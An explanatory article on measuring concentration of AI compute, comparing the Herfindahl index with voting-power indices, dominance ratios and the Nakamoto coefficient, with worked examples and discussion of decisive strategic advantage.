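# Coalition power indices, dominance ratios and entropy as alternatives to the Herfindahl index for AI compute

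## What the Herfindahl index measures, and what a decisive advantage is

A concentration index reduces a list of shares to a single number that measures how far the largest few outweigh the rest. The shares may belong to firms in a market, parties in a parliament or the companies that own the world's computer chips. Economists most often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared shares, and competition authorities use it to screen mergers. Two 2026 studies apply it to the artificial intelligence (AI) industry.

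Much of the worry about AI, however, is that one company or state, or a few acting together, might gather enough computing capacity to overpower or outgrow everyone else, which is a separate concern from prices. Voting theory, information theory and the study of dominant firms offer measures that might capture such a position. Whether these measures do this better than the HHI depends partly on what the HHI is for.

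Compute, the capacity of AI chips to perform calculations, is the main physical input to both training AI models and running them for users. Because chip generations differ widely in speed, analysts count compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the rated speed of an H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022, in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI work. A chip with twice that rating counts as two. The unit ignores memory, the links between chips and the time chips sit idle, so two holders with equal totals may get different amounts of work done. But it puts all holders' stocks on one scale, which is enough to calculate their shares.

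### The index and its use in merger control

For holders with percentage shares s₁ to sₙ,

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Department of Justice's official definition, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), calculates the index by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding the results. For four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%, the index is 2,600. It approaches zero when many small firms share a market evenly and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it.

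Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number, which is how many equal-sized holders would produce the same HHI. The four firms in the example have an effective number of 3.85, slightly below four because their sizes differ. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain, credits this reading to the economist M. A. Adelman, who proposed it in 1969. Albert Hirschman introduced the index in 1945, before Orris Herfindahl, while studying how large states turn the trade dependence of smaller ones into political power. The index's connection with power is therefore older than its use in competition law.

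The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) review mergers in the United States. *Guideline 1* of their 2023 merger guidelines classifies a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The agencies presume a merger illegal if it leaves the market above that level and raises the HHI by more than 100 points, but the merging firms can rebut the presumption. When firms with shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by 2ab.

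The 1,800 threshold dates from 1982. In 2010 the agencies raised it to 2,500 and the required increase to 200 points (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and in 2023 they returned to the older figures. After the change of administration in 2025, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced in a statement that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect. Reed Smith's *New FTC and DOJ leadership somewhat surprisingly sticks with 2023 Merger Guidelines* dates the announcement to 18 February 2025 and reports a matching one from the Justice Department. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats the guidelines as current. The threshold therefore remains the agencies' policy, but the Congressional Research Service left open how far courts would follow them in giving market structure independent weight.

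The agencies also presume a merger illegal if the merged firm would have more than 30% of the market and the HHI would rise by more than 100 points. The Supreme Court had called 30% a threatening share in a 1963 bank merger case. Ordinary merger practice therefore already uses a test of the largest share alongside the sum of squares. These presumptions apply only to mergers, so a company that pushes the HHI of compute past 1,800 by ordering more chips than its rivals does not trigger them.

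### Why squared shares suit a market

The usual economic case for squaring comes from a model that Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Several firms sell an identical product. Each decides how much to produce, taking the output of the others as fixed, and the total determines a single market price P. If firm i has a constant cost of cᵢ per extra unit, its most profitable output satisfies

(P − cᵢ) / P = sᵢ / ε

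where sᵢ is the firm's share as a fraction and ε the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. The left side is the firm's price margin. Large firms have larger margins because a firm that holds back a unit of output earns the higher price on everything else it sells, and a large firm sells more.

To find the average margin in the whole market, one weights each firm's margin by its share and adds up:

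average margin = (s₁² + … + sₙ²) / ε = HHI / (10,000 × ε)

Each firm's share is squared because it appears both in the firm's own margin and in its weight in the average. With an elasticity of 2, a market with an HHI of 2,800 has an average margin of 14%.

The result depends on all of the assumptions. The formula no longer holds if firms compete by setting prices, sell different products or collude. A threat of new entry can also keep margins low whatever the shares. Even within the model, a high HHI is ambiguous, because firms with unequal shares must have unequal costs and the largest firm has the lowest costs. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro, who similarly cautions that concentration may rise because efficient firms win customers.

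The Cournot argument partly carries over to compute. Cloud companies rent out chips, so they have a price margin that the HHI can track. But a laboratory that trains models on its own chips, or a state that stockpiles them, does not sell compute. It has no price margin, so the Cournot argument for squaring shares does not apply to it. The HHI can still serve as a rough summary of inequality among such holders, but without its theoretical link to harm.

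### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), asked whether a single AI project could get so far ahead of its competitors that it gained a decisive strategic advantage. He defined this as a lead, in technology and other respects, large enough to let its holder completely dominate the world. The definition concerns what the leader could do to its rivals and sets no threshold for market share. Compute is only one of the inputs, so a holder of 60% of the world's chips with poor algorithms might lack such an advantage, and a holder of 30% might have one if its rivals were divided or slow to notice.

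Any measure computed from shares of compute is therefore a proxy. Discussions often conflate three worries that a proxy might address.

One definition of a decisive advantage is that a single holder has more than half of all compute. Half is a natural threshold if strength is proportional to compute and the strengths of allies add up. A holder above half would then outweigh all the others combined, while a smaller holder's advantage would depend on the others failing to unite. These are strong assumptions, and models of conflict give reasons to set the threshold higher or lower.

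Another worry is that two or three holders, none of them near half of the compute, may together hold more than half. How dangerous this is depends on whether they can act as one. A parent company and its subsidiary can, and perhaps so can firms under the orders of a single government, but commercial rivals with a supply contract probably cannot. A list of shares doesn't show whether holders can act together.

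Another worry is that a lead may reinforce itself, because the leader's compute earns the money or does the research that brings in more compute. In that case, growth rates matter more than current shares, and a holder with a modest share today may be the main concern. An index computed from shares on a single date cannot detect this without further assumptions.

### Two markets with one index value

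Two invented markets show how far the HHI can be from the worry about a single holder.

| | Market X | Market Y |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | one holder with 52%, 24 with 2% each | 30%, 30%, 30%, 10% |
| Sum of squares | 2,704 + 24 × 4 | 3 × 900 + 100 |
| HHI | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Effective number | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Average Cournot margin, elasticity 2 | 14% | 14% |
| Holder above half | yes | no |

For the HHI's original purpose, the two markets should have the same value. In X, the large firm has a margin of 26% and each small firm has a margin of 1%; in Y, the margins are 15% and 5%. The sales-weighted average is 14% in both, so a customer who buys at random faces the same markup over cost, on average, in either market. The markets differ for someone who fears domination, because one holder in X outweighs the other 24 combined, while no holder in Y outweighs the rest combined.

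The HHI sets only upper and lower bounds on the largest share, m. Since m² is one of the terms in the sum, m cannot exceed the square root of the HHI. Since no holder's share exceeds m, the sum of squares cannot exceed 100 × m, so m is at least the HHI divided by 100. At an HHI of 2,800, the largest share must lie between 28% and 52.9%, and X and Y are close to the two ends of that range.

An HHI of 2,500 or less rules out a majority holder, and an HHI above 5,000 guarantees one. Between those values, there may or may not be one. Every distribution with a majority holder therefore exceeds the 1,800 threshold, but so do many without one. A small coalition, however, can hold a majority at an HHI well below that threshold. If k holders of equal size have just over half of the total and the rest is scattered among very small holders, the HHI is barely above 2,500 / k. That is 1,250 for a pair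 and about 833 for a trio, both well within the range the US agencies regard as tolerable.

### What researchers have computed for AI

Akimitsu calculated or collected HHIs for successive layers of the AI supply chain, with values as of July 2026. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is based on public documents about dealings between organisations. The two studies apply the same formula to very different kinds of share. Cen and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1, so their figures are multiplied by 10,000 in the table.

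| Study | Layer | What a share counts | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akimitsu | AI models | usage on one routing platform | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Akimitsu | Cloud | revenue | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Akimitsu | Chip design tools | market share | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Akimitsu | High-bandwidth memory | market share | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Akimitsu | Advanced chip packaging | market share | 8,100 | 1.2 |
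| Cen and colleagues | All layers | documented relationships | 200 | 51.0 |
| Cen and colleagues | AI models | documented relationships | 360 | 27.6 |
| Cen and colleagues | Compute and hardware | documented relationships | 540 | 18.4 |

Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration is modest among the firms that sell models and cloud services but rises steeply among their suppliers. It is highest for the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only ASML makes. His figures are lower bounds because he leaves out the squared market shares of small suppliers that a source reports only as a group. For example, his figure of 8,100 for advanced packaging counts only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, whose share is about 90%.

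None of the figures for these layers measures how much compute each holder has. The cloud figure comes closest, but Akimitsu labels it a proxy, since it uses revenue in place of installed capacity. Cloud revenue includes a good deal of computing unrelated to AI and omits chips that a company keeps for its own models. Even so, the figure illustrates how the HHI can miss the risk of a coalition. The cloud market's HHI of 1,410 is well below the 1,800 threshold and implies that no firm can have more than 37.5% of the market, yet the three largest firms together have 63%.

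Akimitsu's figures for AI models show how much the HHI depends on who counts as a holder. The shares come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models. By company, the largest share on 20 July 2026 was 19%. Akimitsu also reports that Chinese developers had about 66% of that month's activity and American developers 33%. Treating each country as one holder gives an HHI of roughly 5,400, nearly five times the company figure, and gives China a majority, which no company had. This grouping assumes that a state can direct the firms in its territory, which is the coalition question again. Akimitsu also acknowledges that one platform's traffic is weak evidence about the world's use of AI.

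Cen and colleagues began with 36 model developers and collected more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company posts dated from November 2022 to October 2026. They had a language model extract the relationships described in these texts, such as investments, supply deals and partnerships. They checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand and found that 45 were correct in every field and one was wrong. The sources for the other four were no longer accessible. To calculate the HHI, they kept only established ties between companies and defined a company's share as its fraction of those ties.

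This measures how often a company appears in reported deals. A contract for a few servers counts as much as one for a hundred thousand chips between the same kinds of partner. Cen and colleagues note that weights based on revenue would probably give higher concentration. The low absolute HHI values they report are therefore weak evidence about compute, but the ranking of layers is of some interest. Compute and hardware had the highest HHI of the layers they compared, with an effective number of 18.4 among 740 companies.

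They report that concentration has risen over time, citing increases in three quantities: the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1), the share of ties belonging to the top tenth of companies, and 1/HHI. But a rising 1/HHI means a falling HHI, and so less concentration. The three trends can all be real. When hundreds of companies with one or two ties each enter the data, inequality across the whole list rises and the top tenth includes more companies, while each leading company's share shrinks. The Gini coefficient then rises as the HHI falls. The entry of many tiny companies is close to irrelevant to a question about dominance.

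In a third project, *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose to measure power directly, with a composite indicator of the power that different groups hold over the development of AI. It would combine the bases of power (the resources an actor has), its means (the ways of using them on others), its scope (which of the others' actions it can affect) and its degree (how likely it is to succeed). On this view a stock of chips is only a base of power, which is a fair objection to every measure that starts from shares of compute. The index is so far a framework, with indicators and weights to be chosen through rounds of consultation with experts, and Kim and colleagues have not published values for any company or state.

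X and Y raise the question of who can prevail with whose help. Voting-power indices address that question, but neither the two HHI studies nor this proposal applies one to holdings of compute.

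## Voting-power indices: how often a holder turns a losing coalition into a winning one

In market X the 52% holder can win alone, while in market Y a 30% holder needs one of the other two large holders. Voting-power indices measure this dependence by counting how often a holder turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004), a history of the field, traces the idea to Luther Martin, a delegate to the American constitutional convention of 1787. Martin feared that if each state's representatives voted as a bloc, the large states would have more power than their numbers of votes suggested. He was right that power and votes can differ in this way, but Felsenthal and Machover find that for the thirteen states he had in mind, power would have been almost exactly proportional to votes.

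### The weighted majority game and two indices

A weighted majority game consists of a list of holders, a weight for each and a quota. A coalition is any set of holders. It wins if its combined weight exceeds the quota and loses otherwise. For compute, the weights are percentage shares, and the quota is 50 unless stated otherwise. A holder is pivotal for a losing coalition if the coalition wins once that holder joins. A dummy is a holder that is never pivotal. A holder has a veto if no coalition can win without it, and is a dictator if it can also win alone.

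Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the first widely used index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). Suppose the holders join a coalition one at a time in random order. At some point the running total passes the quota, and the holder who joins at that point is pivotal. Holder i's index is the share of all orderings in which i is the pivotal one:

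φᵢ = Σ t! (n − t − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every coalition for which i is pivotal. Here t is the number of members in that coalition and n is the number of holders. The t members can arrive before i in t! orders and the remaining holders can arrive after i in (n − t − 1)! orders, out of n! orders in all. Each ordering has exactly one pivotal holder, so the holders' indices add to 1.

John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, argued in 1965 for counting coalitions and disregarding the order of arrival. In its modern form his index is

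βᵢ = (number of coalitions for which i is pivotal) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

where 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of coalitions the other holders can form, including the empty one. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, had published an equivalent measure in 1946. He supposed that all the other voters vote at random and asked how far a given voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. If that chance is r, then βᵢ = 2r − 1. According to Felsenthal and Machover, the mainstream literature hardly mentioned Penrose until the late 1990s.

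The holders' Banzhaf values need not add up to 1, so many researchers divide each value by the total to get a normalised index. This changes what the values mean.

### A three-holder game by hand

Suppose A has 50% of the compute, B has 30% and C has 20%. A has exactly half, which does not exceed the quota, so A needs a partner. B and C together also have exactly half and cannot win without A. The six possible orderings are:

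| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal holder |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 80, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 70, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 30, 80, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 30, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 20, 70, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 20, 50, 100 | A |

A is pivotal in four orderings and B and C in one each, so the Shapley–Shubik indices are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

To calculate the Banzhaf index, it is easiest to list the winning coalitions and identify the pivotal members of each. A holder is pivotal if the coalition would lose without it.

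| Coalition | Total | Result | Members it cannot lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | loses | |
| A | 50 | loses | |
| B | 30 | loses | |
| C | 20 | loses | |
| A, B | 80 | wins | A, B |
| A, C | 70 | wins | A, C |
| B, C | 50 | loses | |
| A, B, C | 100 | wins | A |

A appears three times in the last column, and B and C appear once each. For each holder, the other two can form four coalitions, so the Banzhaf indices are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, or 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 after normalisation. Penrose's version gives the same answer: if B and C decide their votes by coin toss, A gets its way 87.5% of the time, and 2 × 0.875 − 1 = 0.75.

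Both indices give A far more than its 50% share. They also give B no more than C, because their ten-point difference never changes a result. *Voting power*, an online tutorial, works through a more extreme case with weights of 49, 49 and 2. Any two of the three holders form a winning coalition, so the holder of 2% has the same index as each holder of 49%.

### Computing larger games

Listing every coalition soon becomes impractical as the number of holders grows. With twenty holders, there are 524,288 coalitions that each holder could join, and more than two quintillion ways to order the holders. In *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, Leech studied British companies whose shareholder lists typically gave games of 300 players or more. He could not search all the subsets, so he used approximation methods.

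For a few dozen holders, dynamic programming gives exact answers. One rounds the shares to whole units and counts how many coalitions have each possible total, without listing them. Let c(k) be the number of coalitions of the other holders whose weights add up to k. At the start there is only the empty coalition, so c(0) = 1. Adding a holder of weight w updates every count:

new c(k) = old c(k) + old c(k − w)

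because a coalition with total k either leaves the new holder out or consists of that holder and a coalition with total k − w. Once all the others are in, one adds up c(k) for every losing total that holder i's weight would lift above the quota.

The same calculation has a compact form as a generating function, a polynomial whose coefficients are the counts. For holder A in the worked game it is

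(1 + x³⁰)(1 + x²⁰) = 1 + x²⁰ + x³⁰ + x⁵⁰

Each exponent is the total of one coalition of B and C. A is pivotal for totals from 1 to 50, and three of the four terms fall in that range. With twenty holders and shares in tenths of a percentage point, this calculation takes about 19,000 additions per holder. The Shapley–Shubik index takes about twenty times as much work because its weights depend on t, so each coalition size needs a separate count. A laptop can handle either calculation. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) released open-source code for both with *Dimensions of Power*, their survey of power indices for explaining the outputs of AI models.

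### Markets X and Y

In X, the 52% holder is a dictator with an index of 1, and the other 24 holders are dummies with an index of 0. In Y, any two of the 30% holders win together, but a 30% holder and the 10% holder lose because they have only 40%. The pivotal holder is therefore always the second of the three large holders to join the coalition, so each large holder has a Shapley–Shubik index of one third and the 10% holder is a dummy. Each large holder's Banzhaf index is one half, or one third after normalisation.

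Both indices thus distinguish two markets with the same HHI of 2,800. *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games* (Weber 1979) uses Y's exact numbers to describe a legislature in which the smallest of four districts would have a vote but no effective representation.

Pivotal counts change in steps, however. Suppose four holders have 39, 30, 21 and 10%. Any two of the largest three win and the smallest is a dummy, as in Y. If two points pass from the third holder to the first, the shares become 41, 30, 19 and 10%. The leader can now win with any one partner and loses only if all three others unite. Its Shapley–Shubik index rises from one third to one half, and each of the others has one sixth, so the 10% holder now has the same index as the 30% holder. The HHI rises only from 2,962 to 3,042. Estimates of compute holdings are uncertain by more than two points, so anyone who reports a power index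 should recalculate it across the plausible range of shares.

### An index applied to an HHI threshold

In *Market Definition* (2024), Koh, an FTC economist, combines the Shapley–Shubik index with the HHI, though for a different purpose. He starts from uncertainty about which firms belong in a market. Leaving firms out usually raises the HHI and can push it above 1,800. He treats the excluded firms as a coalition, which wins if the HHI reaches that threshold without them.

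In his example, five firms with sales of 15, 15, 10, 10 and 10 are certainly in the market, and three firms with sales of 9, 6 and 3 are doubtful. The HHI is 1,439 with all eight firms and 2,083 with only the first five. It reaches 1,800 only if the firm with sales of 9 and at least one of the other two doubtful firms are left out. This is the same game as the three-holder one above, so the indices are again 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and the firm with sales of 6 has the same index as the firm with sales of 3.

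Koh then applied the method to the merger of the supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway, using 2009 data for Washington State. With every type of grocery store in the market, the HHI after the merger was 1,576. Excluding wholesale clubs such as Costco made the merger presumptively illegal, whether or not natural-food and limited-assortment stores were also excluded. Clubs therefore had an index of 1, which the theory calls a "dictator". The result depended on the market definition in 45 local markets, and clubs alone decided it in 18 of them.

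When it is unclear whether to count some holders, such as cloud companies whose chips are only partly for AI, a similar calculation could show whose inclusion determines whether the HHI of compute crosses a threshold. It would measure a holder's effect on the classification, not its power over rivals.

### One large holder and an ocean of small ones

Some distributions have a few large holders and many tiny ones. John Milnor and Lloyd Shapley analysed this case in *Values of Large Games II*, where they called the small players an ocean to suggest their complete lack of order or cohesion. For a single large holder with weight w below one half, the Shapley–Shubik index has a simple formula.

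Let the arrival of all the holders take one unit of time. The ocean has a combined weight of 1 − w and flows in evenly, so by time t a weight of t(1 − w) has arrived. The large holder arrives at a random time, with every moment equally likely. It is pivotal if the ocean has not yet passed one half when it arrives but passes that mark with its help:

t(1 − w) ≤ 1/2 < t(1 − w) + w

Solving for t, the holder must arrive between (1/2 − w)/(1 − w) and (1/2)/(1 − w). The length of this interval is the probability of being pivotal:

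φ = w / (1 − w)

| Share of the large holder | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.67 |
| 48% | 0.92 |
| 50% or more | 1 |

The formula also works well when the small holders are not infinitely small. *Values of Large Games, I* contains a proof that as a block of votes is split among ever smaller players, the index of each remaining player approaches a limit. A 25% holder facing 75 holders of 1% each has an index of 25/76, or 0.329, compared with 0.333 from the formula. In Leech's data, the largest shareholder of the insurer Sun Life had 22.2% of the votes and no other holder had more than 3.5%. His oceanic calculation, which includes the next four shareholders individually, gives 0.284, and the formula gives 0.285.

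If two large holders have equal shares of between 25 and 50%, and the rest is scattered among small holders, each large holder always has an index of one quarter and the small holders together have the remaining half. With shares of 40, 40 and a scattered 20%, the small holders therefore have half of the power with a fifth of the compute. Shapley and Shubik noted in 1954 that two equal large interests leave small holders with more power per share, and thought that this made such a situation highly unstable. Two leading laboratories or states in that position would each have a strong reason to seek the small holders' support, or to buy them.

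Sergiu Hart proved in *Values of Mixed Games* that games combining large players with an ocean of small players generally have infinitely many values, one for each way of placing the large players among the small. The formula w/(1 − w) therefore depends on the assumption that the large holder is equally likely to arrive at any moment.

### Raising the quota

A dictator at one quota may have only a veto at a higher one. *Don't Be a Dummy* (2010), a commentary on shareholder voting, gives the example of a company whose four shareholders hold 51, 20, 19 and 10%. At a majority quota, the 51% shareholder has complete control. If a decision requires at least 75% of the shares, that shareholder can still block any decision but needs the support of two of the other three to pass one. Its Shapley–Shubik index falls to one half, and each of the others rises to one sixth.

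The last two columns use measures that the sociologist James Coleman defined in 1971, as Felsenthal and Machover restate them. A holder's power to prevent is the probability that a decision that passes would have failed without its vote. Its power to initiate is the probability that a decision that fails would have passed with its vote. Both measures assume, as Penrose's model does, that every holder votes at random.

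| Quota | Small partners the 52% holder needs | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two thirds | 8 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 75% | 12 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 20 | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 1 | 0.0004 |

The 52% holder keeps its veto in every row but loses the ability to get its way. Coleman's two measures fit the worry about compute better than a single index does because they separate a decisive advantage, which lets the holder overpower the others, from a veto, which only prevents them from overpowering the holder.

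When one large holder with share w faces an ocean of very small holders, its Shapley–Shubik index is w/(1 − w) at every quota between w and 1 − w. A 25% holder therefore has an index of one third at any quota from 25 to 75%. Above that range the holder gains a veto, but its index falls to (1 − q)/(1 − w), where q is the quota as a fraction. At a 90% quota, the 25% holder's index is 0.13. The index falls because so many small holders must also agree that the large holder is less often the one who turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

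If the quota is below one half, two separate coalitions could both meet it. With a quota of 30% of all compute, for example, each could have enough to dominate everyone else, but they could not both succeed. Game theorists call such games improper, and Felsenthal and Machover point out that they make no sense in cooperative game theory except as parts of larger games. A claim that a 30% holder could prevail therefore has to rest on something outside the game, such as the holder moving first or keeping its rivals divided.

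### Firms inside states

Some holders are more likely to act together than others. Guillermo Owen's extension of the Shapley value handles this with prior unions, which are groups that form before the wider bargaining starts. Naudot and colleagues describe it as applying the Shapley value in two stages, between the groups and within them. In terms of orderings, the members of a union must arrive consecutively. The unions come in random order, and so do the members inside each union. The formula multiplies two weights of the Shapley–Shubik kind:

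ωᵢ = Σ [h! (m − h − 1)! / m!] × [k! (s − k − 1)! / s!]

Here m is the number of unions and s is the number of members in holder i's union. The sum covers every combination of h other unions and k fellow members for which i is pivotal.

Suppose that two of Y's 30% holders are firms in the same state and the other two holders are each in a different state. Together the two firms have 60%, so the pivotal holder is always one of them. The first of the two to arrive is pivotal if the other 30% holder has already arrived, and the second is pivotal otherwise. Each firm is equally likely to come first or second, so each has an index of one half. The remaining 30% holder's index falls from one third to zero, even though it has as many chips as before.

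The two firms gain from this union, since their combined index rises from two thirds to 1. But joining together can also reduce a group's power. At a quota of 90%, all four holders in Y must agree, so each has an index of one quarter. If the two firms merged, the three remaining holders would have one third each, and the merged firm's third would be less than the half the two firms held between them. When everyone's consent is necessary, merging reduces the firms' power because it replaces two vetoes with one.

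Members of a union may not cooperate even when doing so would raise their combined index. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (Aleandri and Dall'Aglio, 2025) gives an example in which merging two players raises their combined power by one sixth, but one of them is never pivotal unless the other is too, so the stronger player has no reason of its own to merge. The paper proposes a measure of whether members need each other. For a pair, an outside coalition counts as +1 if it needs both of them to win and as −1 if either would be enough. For two large holders in Y the average is zero, because they need each other when the third large holder is absent and compete to partner with it when it is present. Owen's method takes the unions as given, so it shows what a state would gain from its firms' compute if it could direct those firms.

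### Are all coalitions equally likely?

Both indices average over hypothetical coalitions, and critics object that real coalitions are not equally likely. Coleman's version of the objection, as Leech summarises it, is that the Shapley–Shubik index gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions, although size seems irrelevant to whether a holder can change the result. With eight holders, each coalition of three others has a weight of 1/280, while the empty coalition has a weight of 1/8. But there are 35 coalitions of three and one empty coalition, so each size has the same total weight. The Banzhaf index weights all coalitions equally, which favours medium sizes because they contain more coalitions.

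Supporters reply that the indices measure the position a set of rules gives each voter, before anyone knows the issues. In 1966 Banzhaf wrote that an objective measure must treat all combinations alike because they are all equally possible in advance. Penrose thought voting was closer to random than voters believed, because a representative's future decisions are hard to predict. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, Coleman (1968) accepted that power under the rules is no basis for predicting behaviour but considered it a useful input to such predictions.

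The reply is weaker for compute than for a parliament, because an assessment of danger should use what people know about alliances, whereas the design of a constitution should not depend on which parties will be friends. Suppose two of Y's large holders are enemies who will never join the same coalition. Then every winning coalition contains the third large holder, which therefore has a veto that is not reflected in its index of one third. Prior unions can model holders that are bound together, and *A Comparison of Power Indices and a Nonsymmetric Generalization* (Shapley, 1977) develops a version of the Shapley–Shubik index that allows for ideological differences. Both methods need evidence about how holders relate to one another.

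The indices also place every holder either inside the coalition or against it. Felsenthal and Machover criticise the game-theoretic approach for not allowing abstention, which some real voting rules treat differently from a no vote. Neutrality could matter even more in a contest over compute. A holder with 40% facing rivals with 35% and 25% is below the majority quota, but if the 25% holder stays neutral, it has more compute than its only remaining opponent.

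### Influence or a prize

The two indices can differ widely. For the 25% holder facing 75 holders of 1%, the Shapley–Shubik index is 0.33 and the Banzhaf index is above 0.99. The gap comes from different assumptions about how the small holders vote. The Banzhaf index treats each one as voting independently, with equal chances of yes and no, so they nearly always split about evenly and the large holder decides the result. In an interpretation by the mathematician Philip Straffin, the Shapley–Shubik index assumes that all holders share the same probability of voting yes, which may be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The small holders then often vote heavily one way and decide the result themselves. A compute leader surrounded by many small holders would therefore have close to dictatorial power if they acted independently, but much less if they tended to act together.

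Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Banzhaf index measures influence, a voter's chance of affecting the outcome, while the Shapley–Shubik index, as its inventors derived it, measures a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. They object that most votes produce no such prize, since a law applies to winners and losers alike. They also point out that the Shapley–Shubik index gives each of n equal members 1/n under both majority rule and unanimity, although a member has different amounts of control under the two rules.

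A struggle for dominance seems more like a contest for a prize than most legislation does, because the winners might take the losers' markets or territory and divide them. In that case, the Shapley–Shubik index is a reasonable guide to how partners would split the gains, provided they can make binding agreements. The absolute Banzhaf index or Coleman's pair of measures is better suited to measuring influence, meaning a holder's ability to bring about a victory in the first place.

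The normalised Banzhaf index is harder to defend. Felsenthal and Machover compare two four-voter games in which a coalition needs three votes to win. In the first game, three voters have one vote each and the fourth has none. In the second, all four have one vote. Moving from the first game to the second raises the first voter's absolute index from 1/4 to 3/8, because there are more pairs that its vote can turn into a winning coalition, but its normalised index falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Someone who looked only at the normalised figures would conclude that the voter had lost influence.

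Weber found a stranger effect when part of the weight is spread over an "ocean" of many small holders. In one example, three large players have 40, 30 and 20%, the ocean has 10%, and a coalition needs 55% to win. As the small players become more numerous, the normalised Banzhaf indices of all three large players approach zero. But if the 40% player takes a tiny amount of weight from the ocean or gives a tiny amount to it, the large players together recover virtually all the power. Weber took this as an argument for the Shapley–Shubik index, the only one in the family he studied whose values always add up to 1 without rescaling. The absolute Banzhaf index also avoids the problem, so either is safer than the normalised form when data on compute are uncertain.

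### Above half, and why half at all

At a majority quota, a holder with 51% of all compute and a holder with 95% both have a power index of 1, while the HHI is at least 2,601 in the first case and at least 9,025 in the second. Calculating the power index at several quotas recovers some of the difference, since a holder remains a dictator at every quota from one half up to its own share. But this only gives the holder's share, which is already known. Power indices are informative mainly when a holder has less than half of all compute, because its position then depends on how the rest is divided.

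The main difficulty is that nobody votes with compute. In a company or a parliament, the rules make the losing side accept the quota, but no rule lets a coalition with 51% of the world's chips direct the holders of the other 49%. Using the voting game for compute therefore relies on the empirical claim that a coalition above the quota could impose its will and one below it could not. This could be false where defence is easy, for example. The result also depends on which quota is chosen. The 52% holder in X is a dictator with a quota of one half but needs eight partners with a quota of two thirds. The formulas work equally well with either quota, so justifying the choice requires a model of how a contest between holders would go.

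## Dominance ratios and entropy measures

Comparing the largest holder directly with its rivals avoids the need for a quota, at the price of assuming which rivals matter.

### The leader against its rivals

The leader-to-runner-up ratio is the largest holder's amount divided by the second largest's, or s₁/s₂ with shares in descending order. In market X, where the leader has 52% and each of the other 24 holders has 2%, the ratio is 26. In market Y, where the shares are 30, 30, 30 and 10%, it is 1. The calculation requires only two figures, which helps when nobody has counted the small holders.

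Economic theory offers some support for looking at the two largest firms. In Stackelberg's model, one firm commits first and the others respond, but the model does not explain which firm leads. *An economic theory of leader choice in Stackelberg models* (Higgins, 1996) derives sufficient conditions for a single firm to lead, and these involve the relative capacities of the two largest firms. However, the result concerns who sets prices, and a price leader may be unable to overpower anyone.

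Comparing the leader with the runner-up assumes that all the other holders stay neutral. If they all unite against the leader instead, the relevant ratio is s₁/(1 − s₁). This is 1.08 in X and 0.43 in Y, and it exceeds 1 only when the leader has a majority. When s₁ is below one half, the ratio is also the Shapley–Shubik index of a single large holder facing an ocean of small ones. The two ratios can lead to different conclusions about the leader's dominance. With shares of 40, 20, 20 and 20%, the leader has twice as much as the runner-up but only two thirds as much as its three rivals combined.

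The leader-to-runner-up ratio reacts strongly to events that hardly matter. If two of X's 2% holders merge, the ratio falls from 26 to 13, though the new holder has only 4% of the market and the HHI rises by only 8 points. A split of the runner-up has the reverse effect. If the leader has 40%, the runner-up has 35% and 25 others have 1% each, splitting the runner-up in half doubles the ratio from 1.14 to 2.29. A weak leader can also have a high ratio. A holder of 10% whose rivals have 1% each has a ratio of 10, but eleven of those rivals together hold more than it does.

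Errors in the data also make the ratio imprecise. If the top two shares are 30% and 25%, each uncertain by three percentage points, the ratio could be anything from 0.96 to 1.5, so even the identity of the leader is uncertain. Herman, Ulrick and Sacher (2014) similarly warn in *Dominance Thresholds* that conclusions about dominance drawn from market shares can lack statistical support.

The smallest majority coalition is the smallest number of holders who together have more than half of the compute. One finds it by adding shares, largest first, until the total passes 50%. It is one in X and two in Y. Blockchain researchers call it the Nakamoto coefficient. It is the only measure in this section designed to address the concern that a few holders might act together.

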